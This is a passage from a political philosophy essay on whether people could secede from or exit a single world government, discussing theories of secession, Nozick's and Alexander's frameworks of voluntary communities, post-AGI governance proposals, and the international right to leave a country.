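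A poor person, like Hume's artisan, may have little chance of leaving even when other countries exist. But the number of people who can currently afford to move does not measure the value of refuge. Many of those who fled Germany in the 1930s had never expected to need another country.

### What internal exit can replace

Competition is the easiest of these benefits to reproduce within a single order, since Tiebout's model describes towns competing within one country. Provinces would have to fund themselves from their own taxes, so that they lost revenue when residents left, and the central government would have to keep the borders between them open. Somin concedes that a world government might open borders that nation-states now close, but he points out that many governments restrict internal migration too. China's household registration system, for example, has long denied many rural migrants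 full access to public services in the cities where they work.

If the borders did stay open, far more governments could compete for a Somali farmer than do today. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a whole society of communities that compete for members. But only the provinces would have to compete, because the central government could tax the farmer wherever she went and so would lose nothing when she moved.

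People could still compare provinces. If one province treated drug addiction as a medical problem and another as a crime, people could see which approach worked better. The leaders of a badly run province could not easily claim that nothing better was possible. But people could compare the central government only with governments of the past, and the central government would also decide how much the provinces could differ.

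Refuge is the hardest function of exit to replace, because moving to another province protects nobody from the central government, even if that province wants to help. Anthony Burns escaped from slavery in Virginia to Boston. Massachusetts had abolished slavery long before, but in 1854 federal troops marched him through the city's streets to a ship that took him back. Other fugitives went on to Canada, which was outside the federal government's jurisdiction.

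## The right to secede when there is only one state

Canada could shelter fugitive slaves because it had a separate government on its own land. Secession could create such a refuge where none existed. If a region seceded from the only state in the world, its people would leave the central government's jurisdiction without moving. Everyone else would have somewhere to flee, provided the region let them in.

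A region that secedes claims much more than an emigrant does. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* quotes Allen Buchanan's point that an emigrant challenges only the state's authority to control exit. A seceding region takes land with it, including mines, ports and reservoirs that the state held on behalf of all its citizens. It also decides as a group, so people who voted against independence get a new government anyway. The remaining citizens of the old state lose fellow taxpayers and may gain a hostile neighbour.

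Philosophers argue mainly about unilateral secession, which is secession without the state's agreement. Even the strictest theories can permit a separation that both sides accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Secession* point out. The hard case is a region that wants to leave a world government without its consent.

Weltman (2018), in *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*, analyses the right to secede as three powers. A group with this right can oblige others not to interfere while it founds its state, to treat that state as they must treat any other, and not to annex it. In his example, the Montagues and Capulets share a state, while the Hatfields and the McCoys each have their own. If the Montagues secede, the Hatfields owe them whatever they already owe the McCoys. In a world with one state, that state's government would bear nearly all of these duties. It would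 also have no established practice of treating other states properly, because it would never have dealt with one.

### Four theories and one region

Suppose one government rules eight billion people and a region of 20 million wants to leave. The region has working courts and hospitals and can pay for them. In a fair vote, 70 per cent choose independence, so roughly 14 million people are in favour and 6 million against.

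On Buchanan's "remedial right only" theory, even a 99 per cent vote to leave does not give the region a right to secede. He compares secession to revolution and allows it only as a last resort against serious and persistent injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lists large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation and persistent violation of autonomy agreements, and has also considered adding a state's refusal to negotiate about autonomy. Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, would add the denial of a people's right to govern itself within the state. If the world government has done none of these things, the region has to stay.

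The right to secede from a singleton therefore depends heavily on how the singleton came to power. The Baltic republics could justify leaving the Soviet Union in 1991 on the ground that it had annexed them unjustly. If a government conquered the whole world, every formerly independent country would have the same ground for leaving. But Buchanan also asks how far back such claims can go, which he calls the problem of a moral statute of limitations. If they expire after a few generations, the claims would lapse if a conqueror with no rivals stayed in power that long.

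Defenders of the remedial theory say it gives states a reason to behave justly, since it permits unilateral secession only from unjust states. That incentive would be weaker for a singleton, because there would be no foreign governments to help a region it oppressed.

Choice theories, also known as plebiscitary theories, do not require a group to have suffered injustice before it may secede. *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* (Webb 2006) explains that in Harry Beran's 1984 version, only a person's own consent can make her a member of a political association. On this view, borders are just only if they reflect people's willingness to live together, and a majority that wants to leave should normally be free to do so.

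Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman reach a similar conclusion without relying on individual consent. They value a group's self-determination for its own sake, but they also require political capacity. As Angell and Huseby (2023) explain in *Secession and Political Capacity*, a seceding group must above all be able to protect its own members' human rights adequately and respect the rights of outsiders. The state it leaves must still be able to do the same. The region of 20 million passes this test easily, and the remaining state would keep 99.75 per cent of the world's people.

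Wellman also argues that the region may take the land. He thinks a state has a claim to territory only because it needs that territory to protect people's rights. If the inhabitants can protect their own rights, the state's claim lapses, much as parents lose authority over a child who has grown up. On this view, a world government could not refuse independence merely because it had always owned all the land.

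Webb asks what liberal reason a group could have for leaving a liberal state that already gives its members all the rights they would have in a new one. He points out that consent is not the source of every duty, since parents cannot end their duties to a child by withdrawing consent. His question is a good one in a world with dozens of liberal states. But when there is only one state, people could have at least one such reason, because they might want a second state to exist in case the first stops being liberal.

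Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz argue that the right to secede belongs to nations, meaning groups that share an encompassing culture. A nation can have this right even when using it would be a bad idea. On their view, the 70 per cent vote would count if the region were something like Catalonia, but not if its people had moved there from all over the world for work. Margaret Moore instead requires a shared political identity and a history of cooperation, which a mixed region might acquire by governing itself as a province for a century. Under either approach, a world government could prevent claims from arising by discouraging separate languages and abolishing provincial governments.

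On the fourth theory, whether a group may secede depends on how its leaving would affect everyone in the world. Weltman argues in *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession* that a group has a right to secede only if its leaving would make the world more just. He imagines secessionists who want to spend their money on an opera house, while their present state would tax them to save five million foreigners from starvation. On his theory they have no right to leave, however large their majority. Weltman admits that this is hardly a right in the usual sense, since it disappears whenever secession would do more harm than good. He also accepts that colonial rule or annexation could in principle be just, which many people will think is enough reason to reject the theory.

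In the example, the effects on eight billion people might far outweigh the wishes of 14 million, but those effects could favour independence. If a second state would protect everyone against a future tyranny, the region might have a right to leave, and perhaps even a duty, although nobody had mistreated it. It would be very hard to know whether a second state would give that protection. Weltman replies to this sort of worry that his theory explains what makes a secession right and need not serve as a procedure for deciding cases. That is a fair reply in moral philosophy, but in a closed world the government that stood to lose the region would probably decide the case.

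### Who would judge and who would recognise the new state

Even today, no impartial body decides whether a group has suffered enough to secede. A region of a world state would have to take its complaint to that state's own courts. This is not always hopeless. The Supreme Court of Canada, a court of the state that Quebec's separatists wanted to leave, ruled that a clear vote for secession would oblige the Canadian government to negotiate in good faith. The ruling matters because Canadian governments generally obey their courts.

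Choice theories require less judgment, because counting votes is easier than assessing injustices. But someone still has to hold the vote, and the state may try to stop them. When Catalonia organised an independence referendum in 2017, Spanish police raided polling places to prevent it.

New states usually want recognition from existing ones because it brings access to trade agreements and international loans, and a part in making international law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that existing states could protect minorities by recognising a new state only if it gives credible assurances about their rights. A region that seceded from the only existing state could seek recognition only from the government it had left. That government might require such assurances, but it might equally demand a military base.

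Agreeing on the terms of a separation would also be harder than it is now. Tushnet (2025), in *E Uno Plures*, argues that a negotiated secession turns bargaining over domestic law into bargaining over treaties, and that existing treaties make this easier by serving as models. After a century of world government, the only models would be old treaties in archives. If the two sides disagreed about what a treaty meant, there would be no third country to mediate.

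### Whether the rest of the world would be harmed

Norway's secession from Sweden was peaceful, but Croatia's from Yugoslavia set off a war with ethnic massacres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this contrast that no single theory fits every case. It would be unreasonable to make Norway prove that Sweden had oppressed it. But where secession is likely to cause mass violence, a majority's preference is not enough, and others may be entitled to prevent it.

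Secession from a singleton could eventually lead to war. A region of 20 million people could not fight the rest of the world alone, but once independent it could become a rival of the remaining state and form alliances with other regions that left. Altman and Wellman's test does not obviously cover this risk, because the remaining state could still run its schools and courts well while it prepared for a war that had previously been impossible. They do say that the right to secede should give way if using it would endanger global peace, so they could accept a ban on secession in such a case while insisting that the region has lost something it had a right to.

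However, the government could not cite just any harm to block secession. Angell and Huseby point out that a state could otherwise veto any secession by threatening to poison its own people's drinking water, since the remainder would then fail the capacity test. The same reasoning applies to a world government that says it would respond to a secession by imposing martial law on everybody else, because the government itself would be responsible for its citizens' suffering.

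Secession would end the world state's supremacy. Its rulers may well dislike being open to challenge, but their subjects could benefit, because they could compare their government with another one and some of them could move. Not many could move, however. If 15 per cent of the world's six billion adults wanted to leave and only one in a hundred of those went to the new state, nine million people would arrive in a country of 20 million.

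### Endless subdivision

If a region of 20 million people has the right to leave, a town inside it may want to leave too. Splitting the world's eight billion people into states of 20 million would produce 400 states, about twice as many as there are now. Splitting them into states the size of Aran, a Pyrenean community of about 10,000 people within Catalonia, would produce 800,000.

Altman and Wellman think their capacity test prevents this, because tiny states could not protect their people's rights. Angell and Huseby disagree. Monaco covers less than two square kilometres, but it is rich enough to provide good schools and hospitals. Jeff Bezos could declare one of his warehouses a state with a hundred citizens and fly in doctors and tutors. Poorer communities could pool their services. Military weakness does not disqualify tiny states either, since Altman and Wellman themselves hold that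 a group keeps its right to self-determination even if somebody might unjustly attack it. A world government therefore could not reject a region's claim to independence on the grounds of military weakness if the government's own army were the only one that threatened the region.

The argument implies that a hermit in the woods may secede alone. The state has already educated her, she can feed herself, and like any competent adult she may refuse medical treatment, so she passes the capacity test. This makes the theory hard to distinguish from the view that governments need each person's consent, a view Altman and Wellman reject. Angell and Huseby accept the result and think it is mostly attractive, because it lets people live under the political arrangements they want.

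Subdivision might do little damage while a strong common government kept the peace and trade open. But each departure would leave that government with fewer people and less revenue. Eventually the remaining state would barely be able to function, and under the capacity test the next region would not be allowed to leave. A region's right to secede would then depend on how many others had left before it, so every region would have a reason to leave early.

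### Secession by the rich

A wealthy region might secede to avoid paying for poorer ones. Wellman answers that a rich spouse may divorce a poor one but may have to go on supporting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can reliably make an independent country pay the way a court can make a former spouse pay. A singleton would have an advantage over an ordinary state here, since what remained of it would be strong enough to collect the money, though also strong enough to collect more than it was owed.

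Angell and Huseby propose a stricter rule than Altman and Wellman's. Secessionists must leave everyone else with as much of the relevant resources per head as they keep themselves. Suppose one person in 400 lives in the seceding region, which has resources worth $100,000 per head, while the rest of the world has $20,000 per head. Under the rule, everyone would end up with $20,200, so each person in the region would give up $79,800 and each person elsewhere would gain $200.

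If a seceding region had to share its resources equally with the state it left, nobody would secede to save money. But this rule would demand far more of a region leaving a world state than of Catalonia, which would have to share only with the rest of Spain. The region would have to share equally with the rest of the world. Many people would consider that too much to ask in return for independence, especially if the world government had tolerated the inequality while the region stayed.

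### Secession as a threat

A region can benefit from a right to secede without using it. Sunstein (1991), in *Constitutionalism and Secession*, argued against writing such a right into a constitution. Democracy requires people to argue with one another on grounds of principle and to accept losing, but a minority that can threaten to secede whenever it loses has something close to a veto.

Buchanan replies that a constitution can make secession difficult without making it impossible, as the United States constitution does with amendments. It could require a large majority and a waiting period. The region in the example would meet a two-thirds threshold but not a three-quarters one, and a waiting period would show whether people still wanted independence after a quarrel had died down.

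These safeguards depend on the central government not changing the makeup of the electorate in the meantime. If it moved a little over a million loyal settlers into the region, the vote for independence would fall below two-thirds even if nobody changed their mind.

The threat to leave could be unusually powerful under a singleton. The government would hardly miss one region's taxes, but if that region's independence ended its supremacy, it might concede a great deal to keep the region. Other regions would notice and make demands of their own. But some fear of secession might be good for a world government, since it would have no foreign rivals to fear. Sunstein's argument is also strongest where those who lose a vote today can hope to win a later one. A religious community that will always be outvoted on the questions it cares about most has less reason to keep trying, although autonomy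 short of independence might satisfy it.

### The people who lost the vote

A right to secede might seem to save the consent argument, because if regions are free to leave a world government and choose to stay, perhaps their people have accepted it. A referendum would be better evidence of consent than residence, since those who voted to stay could have voted to leave.

Letting regions vote to secede does not secure the consent of each individual, which Locke required. If the 15 per cent of people who want to leave are spread evenly around the world, they will lose every referendum by 85 to 15. The right to secede helps dissenters only where they live close enough together to form a majority in a region.

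In the example, the 6 million who voted against independence have a different complaint. They were content with the world government and now have to live under another one. They are also the first people in the example who can leave one state for another, by moving back across the new border. If they stay, that might count as some degree of consent, though Hume's objection that poor people cannot afford to move would apply to many of them. The new state could make staying easier by offering dual citizenship and compensation for their losses.

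It might also drive them out. The legal philosopher Matthew Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make forced population transfers almost inevitable in practice, although the theorists do not support such transfers. In Quebec, many indigenous people have opposed independence because they fear faring worse outside Canada. A defender of choice theories can reply that they could secede from Quebec in turn, but Weltman doubts that this answer is adequate.

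If the 6 million may secede in turn, so may whoever loses the next vote, and someone will always be outvoted until each dissenter can secede alone, like the hermit. A right to secede can therefore fully repair the consent argument only if it sets no limit on subdivision. Any rule that sets a limit to keep governments workable will leave some people under a state they have not accepted.

### Whether it would still be a singleton

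By Bostrom's definition, no region can leave a singleton without the singleton's consent, but the singleton could let a region go. Whether it would still be a singleton depends on what it could do afterwards.

Suppose the region gets its own flag, army and courts, and the central government gives it no orders but could easily retake it. The region is legally independent, but in terms of power the singleton still exists, so moving there is still internal exit. On Pettit's view, the region's people are still dominated, however rarely the central government interferes.

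If the region could resist, or if something else reliably prevented the centre from taking it back, the singleton would have ended. The definition allows a supreme power to give up its supremacy, so a singleton could respect a right to secede and remain a singleton until a region successfully used that right.

A singleton might also permit many secessions without expecting any one of them to weaken it much. Losing one region of 20 million people would leave its power almost unchanged, but 200 such regions would contain half the world's people. A singleton that depended on taxpayers and soldiers would eventually have to refuse further secessions or lose its supremacy, while one that depended on machines it kept for itself could let nearly everyone leave and remain as powerful as before.

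A moral right to secede is compatible with a singleton, because a government can have a duty not to retake a region that it is able to retake. The region's independence would then depend on the government continuing to do its duty.

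## Designs for many self-governing communities under one order

A community can sometimes live by its own rules without independence. A sect that wants its own schools and Sabbath, for example, may not mind who commands the army. A common government could keep the peace and leave nearly everything else to thousands of communities, and anyone who disliked one community could move to another. Writers have worked out several versions of this plan, which differ over what the common government does, who may found a community, who pays, and where people go if no community suits them.

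### Nozick's imagined worlds

Robert Nozick gave the best-known design of this kind in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks the reader to imagine a world to live in, including its other inhabitants, who have the same power and can each stay or imagine a different world and go there. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that neither leaving a world nor creating one takes any resources or effort in this model.

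The reader may not decide what the other inhabitants want. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that the model would be trivial without this rule. Without it, a man could make himself king of people who most enjoyed serving him. Under the rule, his subjects would soon leave for a world with no king.

Nozick calls a world an association if everyone in it is free to leave. He calls worlds that forbid some of their inhabitants to leave "east-berlins", according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book.

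An association has to treat its members well enough to keep them. Suppose yours produces goods worth 100 with you in it and 90 without you. It gains from your membership as long as your share is less than 10. If it gives you 4, another association that would also gain 10 from you can offer 5, and the bidding can continue until one offers nearly 10. Nozick concludes that competition would give people roughly what they add. You would not have to move to get it, because your own association could match the best offer.

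If there are no rival associations to bid for you, your association needs to give you only slightly more than you could get by living alone, which may be close to nothing. If there are rivals, but the best of them would gain only 6 from having you as a member, competition guarantees you about 6, and you have to bargain for anything more.

By the same reasoning, people who contribute little would fare badly. No association interested only in output would bid for a disabled woman if her care would cost more than she could contribute.

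Bader notes that real communities, unlike imagined worlds, can be expensive to move between and can coerce people. If another community offers you 10 but moving costs you 7, your present community can keep you by giving you just over 3. Bader therefore holds that members must be able to leave without cost or coercion for a community's stability to show that it suits them.

Nozick wanted many communities partly because he thought nobody knew enough to design one for everybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he compared utopian planners to cavemen trying to design the best possible society for all time. He thought people would learn more by trying different communities, copying those that worked and leaving those that didn't. A small minority could also live as it wished without winning an election. In 1978 Nozick observed that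 about 6 per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz. A party with that share of the vote could not have made Israel a country of communes.

### What the common government would do

Nozick thought the closest real counterpart to the model is a minimal state, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. It would also protect each community's independence and each person's freedom to join and leave. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he says elsewhere in the chapter that the framework might have no central authority. He does not explain who would then stop a community that refused to let its members leave.

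The political theorist Chandran Kukathas comes closer to doing without a central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he describes a free society as a set of overlapping jurisdictions that tolerate one another, with no hierarchy among them. A community has authority over its members because they acquiesce in it and are free to leave. He argues that the state should keep the peace but should not try to make the communities liberal. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin attacked this conclusion on behalf of women inside those communities. Michael Otsuka's confederation of voluntary associations has a somewhat stronger central authority, with a common body to regulate relations among the member societies.

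The blogger Scott Alexander described a centre in more detail, in an essay that Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) reprints. A wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago, and like-minded groups sail off to found communities there. Conservative Christians found one, and so do lesbian separatists and people who want to live without regulations on business. The communities form a united government, UniGov, with an army to stop them from invading one another. UniGov then takes on more work:

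- It stops communities from harming others through pollution.
- It stops them from broadcasting into communities that don't want to hear from them.
- It enforces strict laws on how parents bring up children.
- It teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to reach them.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks, and destroys any city that tries to hold them back.

UniGov inspects families, teaches in every school and polices broadcasts, which is much more than keeping the peace, although Alexander says it does "very very little". It needs most of these powers to make the right to leave usable. A girl cannot use that right if her parents have taught her that everyone outside is damned, so someone has to tell her otherwise and make her parents allow it. The common government therefore needs more power over communities if it is to protect their members better.

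Alexander does not say how UniGov chooses its officials, who commands its army, or whether the communities have any vote in it. He imagines that everyone is proud to belong to the Archipelago and most people pay its taxes happily. Such loyalty would help, but residents would have no obvious remedy if UniGov stopped deserving it.

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, proposes a democratic world federation for the period after AGI. It would protect free movement, let dissatisfied groups found new communities, and contain cultures that try to absorb the others. Ramsahoye also points out that if communities can shut out foreign ideas, as Alexander would allow, the filter that helps preserve their way of life also keeps members from learning that they might prefer another. The article suggests that if defences against an expansionist culture failed, the federation might have to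 exclude that culture or even eliminate it. A federation with that power could use it against any community it labelled expansionist.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. They imagine a looser order in which people and AI systems have settled a large part of space. Some planets govern themselves with little outside input, and planets belong to layers of federations, with larger federations having weaker rules. The widest layer would require little more than peaceful relations. Whether such a federation was a singleton would depend on who controlled the strongest forces, since a layer that makes few rules could still defeat all the others.

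### Land for new communities

Nozick's dreamers get new land by imagining it, and Otsuka also assumes that land is plentiful. Bertram's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) quotes Otsuka's description of an enormous archipelago with more good islands than anyone needs and cheap, fast travel among them. Any group may claim an island if it leaves "enough and as good" for everyone else. Someone who wants to live alone can take an island and found a "monity", a state with one citizen.

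Otsuka lets founders choose almost any constitution. In one of his examples, the owner of an island models a society on the court of Versailles, and newcomers enter a fair lottery to decide who will be a duke and who will be a peasant. The losers have to accept the result if they entered freely and had good alternatives.

Bertram objected that societies allow bankruptcy and divorce because people make promises they later regret. Otsuka replied in the comments that such laws protect the poor and powerless, and that equals should be free to enter even a marriage with no exit. He would require a very high standard of consent, which teenagers in love would probably not meet. Bertram answered that inequality could not be the whole explanation, because rich people have poor judgement too. Under Otsuka's rule, a convert who joined a theocracy at twenty and lost her faith at forty could be kept there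 because she had once agreed to stay. Under Alexander's rule, by contrast, UniGov will fly out any resident who wants to leave, whatever she once agreed to.

Alexander concedes that the real Earth has no spare archipelago. A government could set land aside, but it would have to take the land from somebody. Space is the obvious frontier, and MacAskill discusses the seizure of its unowned resources in *How to make the future better*. Goldstein and Salib quote his worry that the allocation will be "seizers keepers", meaning that the first country or company to reach a resource holds it indefinitely. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse have raised several alternatives without endorsing them, including common ownership, a ban on developing space, and an equal share for every person.

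Equal shares would help people who want to found communities. In a world of eight billion, 10,000 dissenters could pool their shares and hold 1/800,000 of the total, without asking any existing community for land. The rule would need a definition of who counts as a person. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create the most voters, and anyone could multiply claims to territory the same way.

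Goldstein and Salib think that common ownership would weaken the incentive to use resources well, while very small shares would be expensive to trade and reassemble. They prefer property rights in medium-sized bundles, even if the first to arrive get them. They argue that the first owners need not stay dominant, because trade moves resources to those who can use them best. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates its market today.

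That argument is reasonable for oil and steel, but the founders of a community need more than a good price. A group that buys an asteroid owns it but still has to obey whoever has jurisdiction over it. The group would also have to be able to afford the asteroid, whereas Alexander's settlers get their ship for nothing. The United States government broke up Standard Oil, but no government could break up a firm that had seized the solar system if that firm were the strongest power there.

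### Who pays

A small common government still costs money. In Nozick's account, a minimal state could arise from agencies that sell protection, so people would pay the state mainly for keeping them safe. Alexander's communities contribute to a common army, and UniGov also collects taxes.

Leaving also costs money. Otsuka supposes that a person who leaves receives full compensation, even for losing friends and other social ties. A commenter on Bertram's post called this farcical, arguing that no libertarian thinks a firm owes money to workers who resign. Otsuka answered that landholders owe the money if they claimed territory and ignored what others would lose by living elsewhere, because they then did not leave enough and as good for others. The compensation could be very large, and under a world government there would be no outsiders to share the bill.

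Alexander worries about people who leave for selfish reasons. Parents might move to a community with excellent schools and high taxes, then leave once their children have grown up. He suggests that UniGov should charge them higher taxes in their new home and pass the money to the old one. But a lesbian who fled the Christian community would then be subsidising the people who oppressed her, so perhaps UniGov should keep the money. She would still pay the higher taxes, and to exempt her, UniGov would have to judge why each person had left.

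### People without a community

On Otsuka's islands, a person whom no community accepts can at least live alone. Nozick does not require any community to accept her either, though the minimal state would still protect her from violence. In a 1992 article, Kukathas said that freedom to leave a group depends above all on a wider society that is open to those who leave. In Alexander's design, UniGov's capital is such a society because it takes in anyone who wants to come. This is the most practical of these answers, although the capital is the only place where UniGov makes all the rules.

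Harry Beran proposed a "dissenters' territory" for people who refuse to consent to the state. They could move there even if no foreign country would admit them, so this is the proposal most relevant to a closed world. George Klosko dismisses it in a footnote to *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*. He objects that Beran says little about what the territory would be like. More importantly, he thinks that having to choose between consenting and moving there would be as coercive as having to choose between consenting and emigrating, with the added stigma of living among official dissenters.

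Klosko's reason draws on one of Beran's examples, in which a hospital admits a man who will die without treatment only after he promises to follow its rules. Beran says the promise binds him although he had no real alternative. Klosko agrees, but only because the hospital did not make the man ill. If its agent had infected him with a virus that only this hospital could treat, his promise would not bind him. In Klosko's view, a state that tells an eighteen-year-old to consent or leave her home has created her predicament to get her consent.

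The objection applies when dissenters have to move to the territory. A government could instead let them choose between moving there and staying at home. This would not be coercive, but staying would not count as consent, so the government would still have to ask those who stayed whether they consented. The territory would be useful as a refuge even if it did not help to produce consent.

The political theorist Michael Walzer suggested that dissenters who stay could live as "resident aliens at home", without a vote but also without a duty to fight in most of the state's wars. They would still have to obey the law and help defend the country against destruction. Klosko asks where these remaining duties come from if dissenters have refused to consent. He also doubts that the prospect of losing the vote would persuade many people to take on a citizen's duties, since about half of eligible Americans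 at the time did not vote even in presidential elections. Walzer's proposal would benefit dissenters even less under a world government, because it mainly excuses them from foreign wars, which would no longer exist.

### Viatopia and its liberal critics

Some recent writers on advanced AI think it is too early to choose among such designs. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before deciding where to go. A viatopia might have great wealth, little risk of catastrophe, good ways of debating values, and many options still open.

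This leaves open who would govern, who could found a community and where dissenters would live. In a note, MacAskill says one could read Nozick's framework as a proposal for viatopia. He counts Alexander's Archipelago as similar, along with his own earlier idea of a "morally exploratory world", in which the best societies win out over time because people freely choose them. For that to happen, people must be able to tell which societies are better and move to them. Nozick's bidding also rewards communities for attracting productive members, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for being good.

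MacAskill's conditions include enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the new structures. Such stability would protect a right to move between communities from a future tyrant, but it would equally protect mistakes in the original design. David Mathers pointed out in a comment on the essay that it does not mention concentration of power. MacAskill discusses that danger in *How to make the future better*, where he argues for preventing any single country from becoming dominant after AGI, because even a democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needed human labour.

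Goldstein and Salib call viatopia "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but could lead to illiberal policies. They focus on MacAskill's formal definition of a viatopia as a society with an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could seize power and end democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. A liberal strategy would certainly produce one worth 45 per cent. If failure is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, which is much worse, but it is the only strategy with any chance of reaching the threshold.

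The example is a good warning against pursuing the threshold regardless of what else is lost. It is weaker as an objection to MacAskill, because he defines what counts as a viatopia without telling anyone to maximise the chance of one. Goldstein and Salib themselves say they are unsure which strategy a viatopian would choose.

They make a similar complaint about the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible. At 3 per cent annual growth, the economy would become more than 350 times larger in two centuries, so they suspect that a government could keep the period calm only by blocking growth. If it did so by preventing expansion into space, dissenters would also lose places where they might settle.

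Goldstein and Salib's plan relies on power staying divided. If AGI arises in liberal democracies, they see no obvious route from it to one dominant institution, since elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent that. MacAskill and Hadshar describe a possible route, in which one project gains its lead before anyone can restrain it. If that happened, the upper layers of a federation would be too weak to restrain the project.

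### The authority nobody can leave

In all the designs with a strong centre, people can leave their community but not the common government that protects their right to leave. Suppose you would add 10 units of value to any community you joined, and the common government takes 6 of them wherever you live. Communities can then offer you at most 4 to join. If yours keeps most of the 4, you can move to one that keeps less, but the common government will still take 6.

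Choosing a community does not amount to accepting the common government, even if its charter includes a clause accepting UniGov's authority and members read it before joining. If every charter contains that clause, nobody can avoid it by choosing a different community. Similarly, a diner who chooses a restaurant agrees to pay for her meal, but she does not agree to a tax that the city adds to every restaurant bill. The city may have good reasons for the tax, but her choice of restaurant is not one of them.

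Alexander's conservative Christians could have a complaint of this kind. They can ban pornography and pray together all day, but UniGov still sends a teacher to tell their children about the lesbian community on the next island. If they object to the class, moving to another island or founding a new community wouldn't help, because UniGov would send a teacher there too.

Nozick expected nearly all utopians to accept his framework, except for "imperialistic" ones, who want to force everybody into a single kind of community. Parents who object only to the class are not imperialists, because they don't want to control anyone else's children. It may still be right to overrule them for their children's sake, but that is a reason to govern them without their consent.

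By Bader's test, the fact that nobody leaves the framework is not evidence that it suits anyone. Such a framework is not necessarily an east-berlin, since it may have no rule against leaving. But if it could let a group settle beyond its control and refuses, it acts like an east-berlin, however many communities it contains.

A wide choice of communities could still reduce how much the common government has to justify. Suppose again that 15 of every 100 people would leave if they could. Perhaps 12 of them object to their province's religion, schools or taxes, and would be content in a different community. Given that choice, they would live mostly under rules they had chosen, which they cannot do now. No choice among communities would help the other 3, who object to the common government itself. In a world with six billion adults, they would number 180 million.

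The common government's authority over those 180 million would have to rest on necessity, on fair control of its decisions, or on some other ground that does not require consent. Necessity can support functions that no community could perform for itself, such as preventing wars and freeing people from communities that hold them captive. It gives much less support to taxing people who leave or deciding which cultures are too expansionist to tolerate.

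Kukathas's design avoids the problem to the extent that it has no supreme authority. People would then depend on their community to let them leave, or on neighbours willing to confront a community that refused. UniGov can offer a stronger guarantee of individual exit because it can defeat any community, including one that wants to leave the Archipelago.

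## What a right to leave needs in order to be usable

A right to leave a community does little for people who have nowhere to go and no means of supporting themselves. International law does not currently guarantee them a destination or a means of support, though it does protect the right to leave. Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone "the right to leave any country, including his own". Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, makes this right legally binding.

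*General Comment No. 27* (1999) is a detailed official account of what article 12 requires, issued by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. The committee says a government may not make leaving depend on a person's reasons or on how long she will be away. The government must issue passports, even to citizens living abroad. It may stop people from leaving only under a clear law, and only when necessary for purposes such as national security or public health. It may not keep someone in merely because she knows state secrets.

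The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives people a right to leave any country, but no right to enter another. The Human Rights Committee explained in *General Comment No. 15* (1986) that foreigners have no right under the Covenant to enter a state or live there, and that each state may in principle decide whom to admit. Every government could therefore respect a woman's right to leave and still refuse to let her in.

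The UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, reported that there were 41.6 million refugees at the end of 2025 (*Global Trends*, 2026). It estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement that year, but only 81,800 arrived in a new country through resettlement or sponsorship, about one for every 35 in need. It also estimated that 4.5 million people were stateless, with no country recognising them as citizens, and thought the true number was probably much higher.

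Another 68.7 million people had fled conflict or violence but were still in their own countries, without the formal protections refugees have. Under a world government, nobody who fled would cross an international border, so everyone who is now a refugee would also lack those protections unless the government created new ones. The right to leave a country would no longer apply, and only the other right in article 12, to move freely within a country, would still be useful.

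### Why someone has to let people in

Sharp thinks the right to emigrate needs three grounds because each covers cases that the others miss. One ground, the protection of basic rights, explains why a state that fails to protect someone may not stop her from seeking protection elsewhere, but it does not explain why Norway, whose citizens' rights are safe at home, must let them leave.

Freedom of movement covers the Norwegians, since they too have an interest in choosing where to live and work. But if this were the only ground for objecting to an exit ban, how wrong the ban was would depend on how many options it closed off. Sharp imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then forbids emigration. This ban leaves Canadians far more places to go than it would have in the smaller Canada, yet in one respect it seems just as bad.

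Sharp therefore adds an argument from social equality. Officials have power over citizens that even a good democracy cannot fully equalise, and this inequality is worse when citizens cannot escape it. Similarly, an unequal marriage is worse in a country that bans divorce than in one that makes it easy, even for a wife who would never divorce.

If Sharp's Canada grew to cover the Earth, its citizens could go anywhere, and the government would not need to ban emigration. But they would still be permanently subject to one particular government, which Sharp thinks is in one way worse than having to live under some government or other. In a footnote, Sharp takes this as some reason to prefer a world of many states to a world state, but allows that a world state's benefits might outweigh it.

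The option of leaving cannot reduce anyone's subordination if every other country turns her away. Sharp argues that states that send people back help keep them under their rulers, much as slave catchers helped make a master's power inescapable. These states therefore have a shared duty to ensure that each person is admitted to at least one decent country, though no single state has to admit everyone who asks. Admission to North Korea would not satisfy this duty. Sharp would prefer a system that gave people several options and let families move together, but he leaves open how much of the burden receiving states must accept.

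### What people owe when they leave

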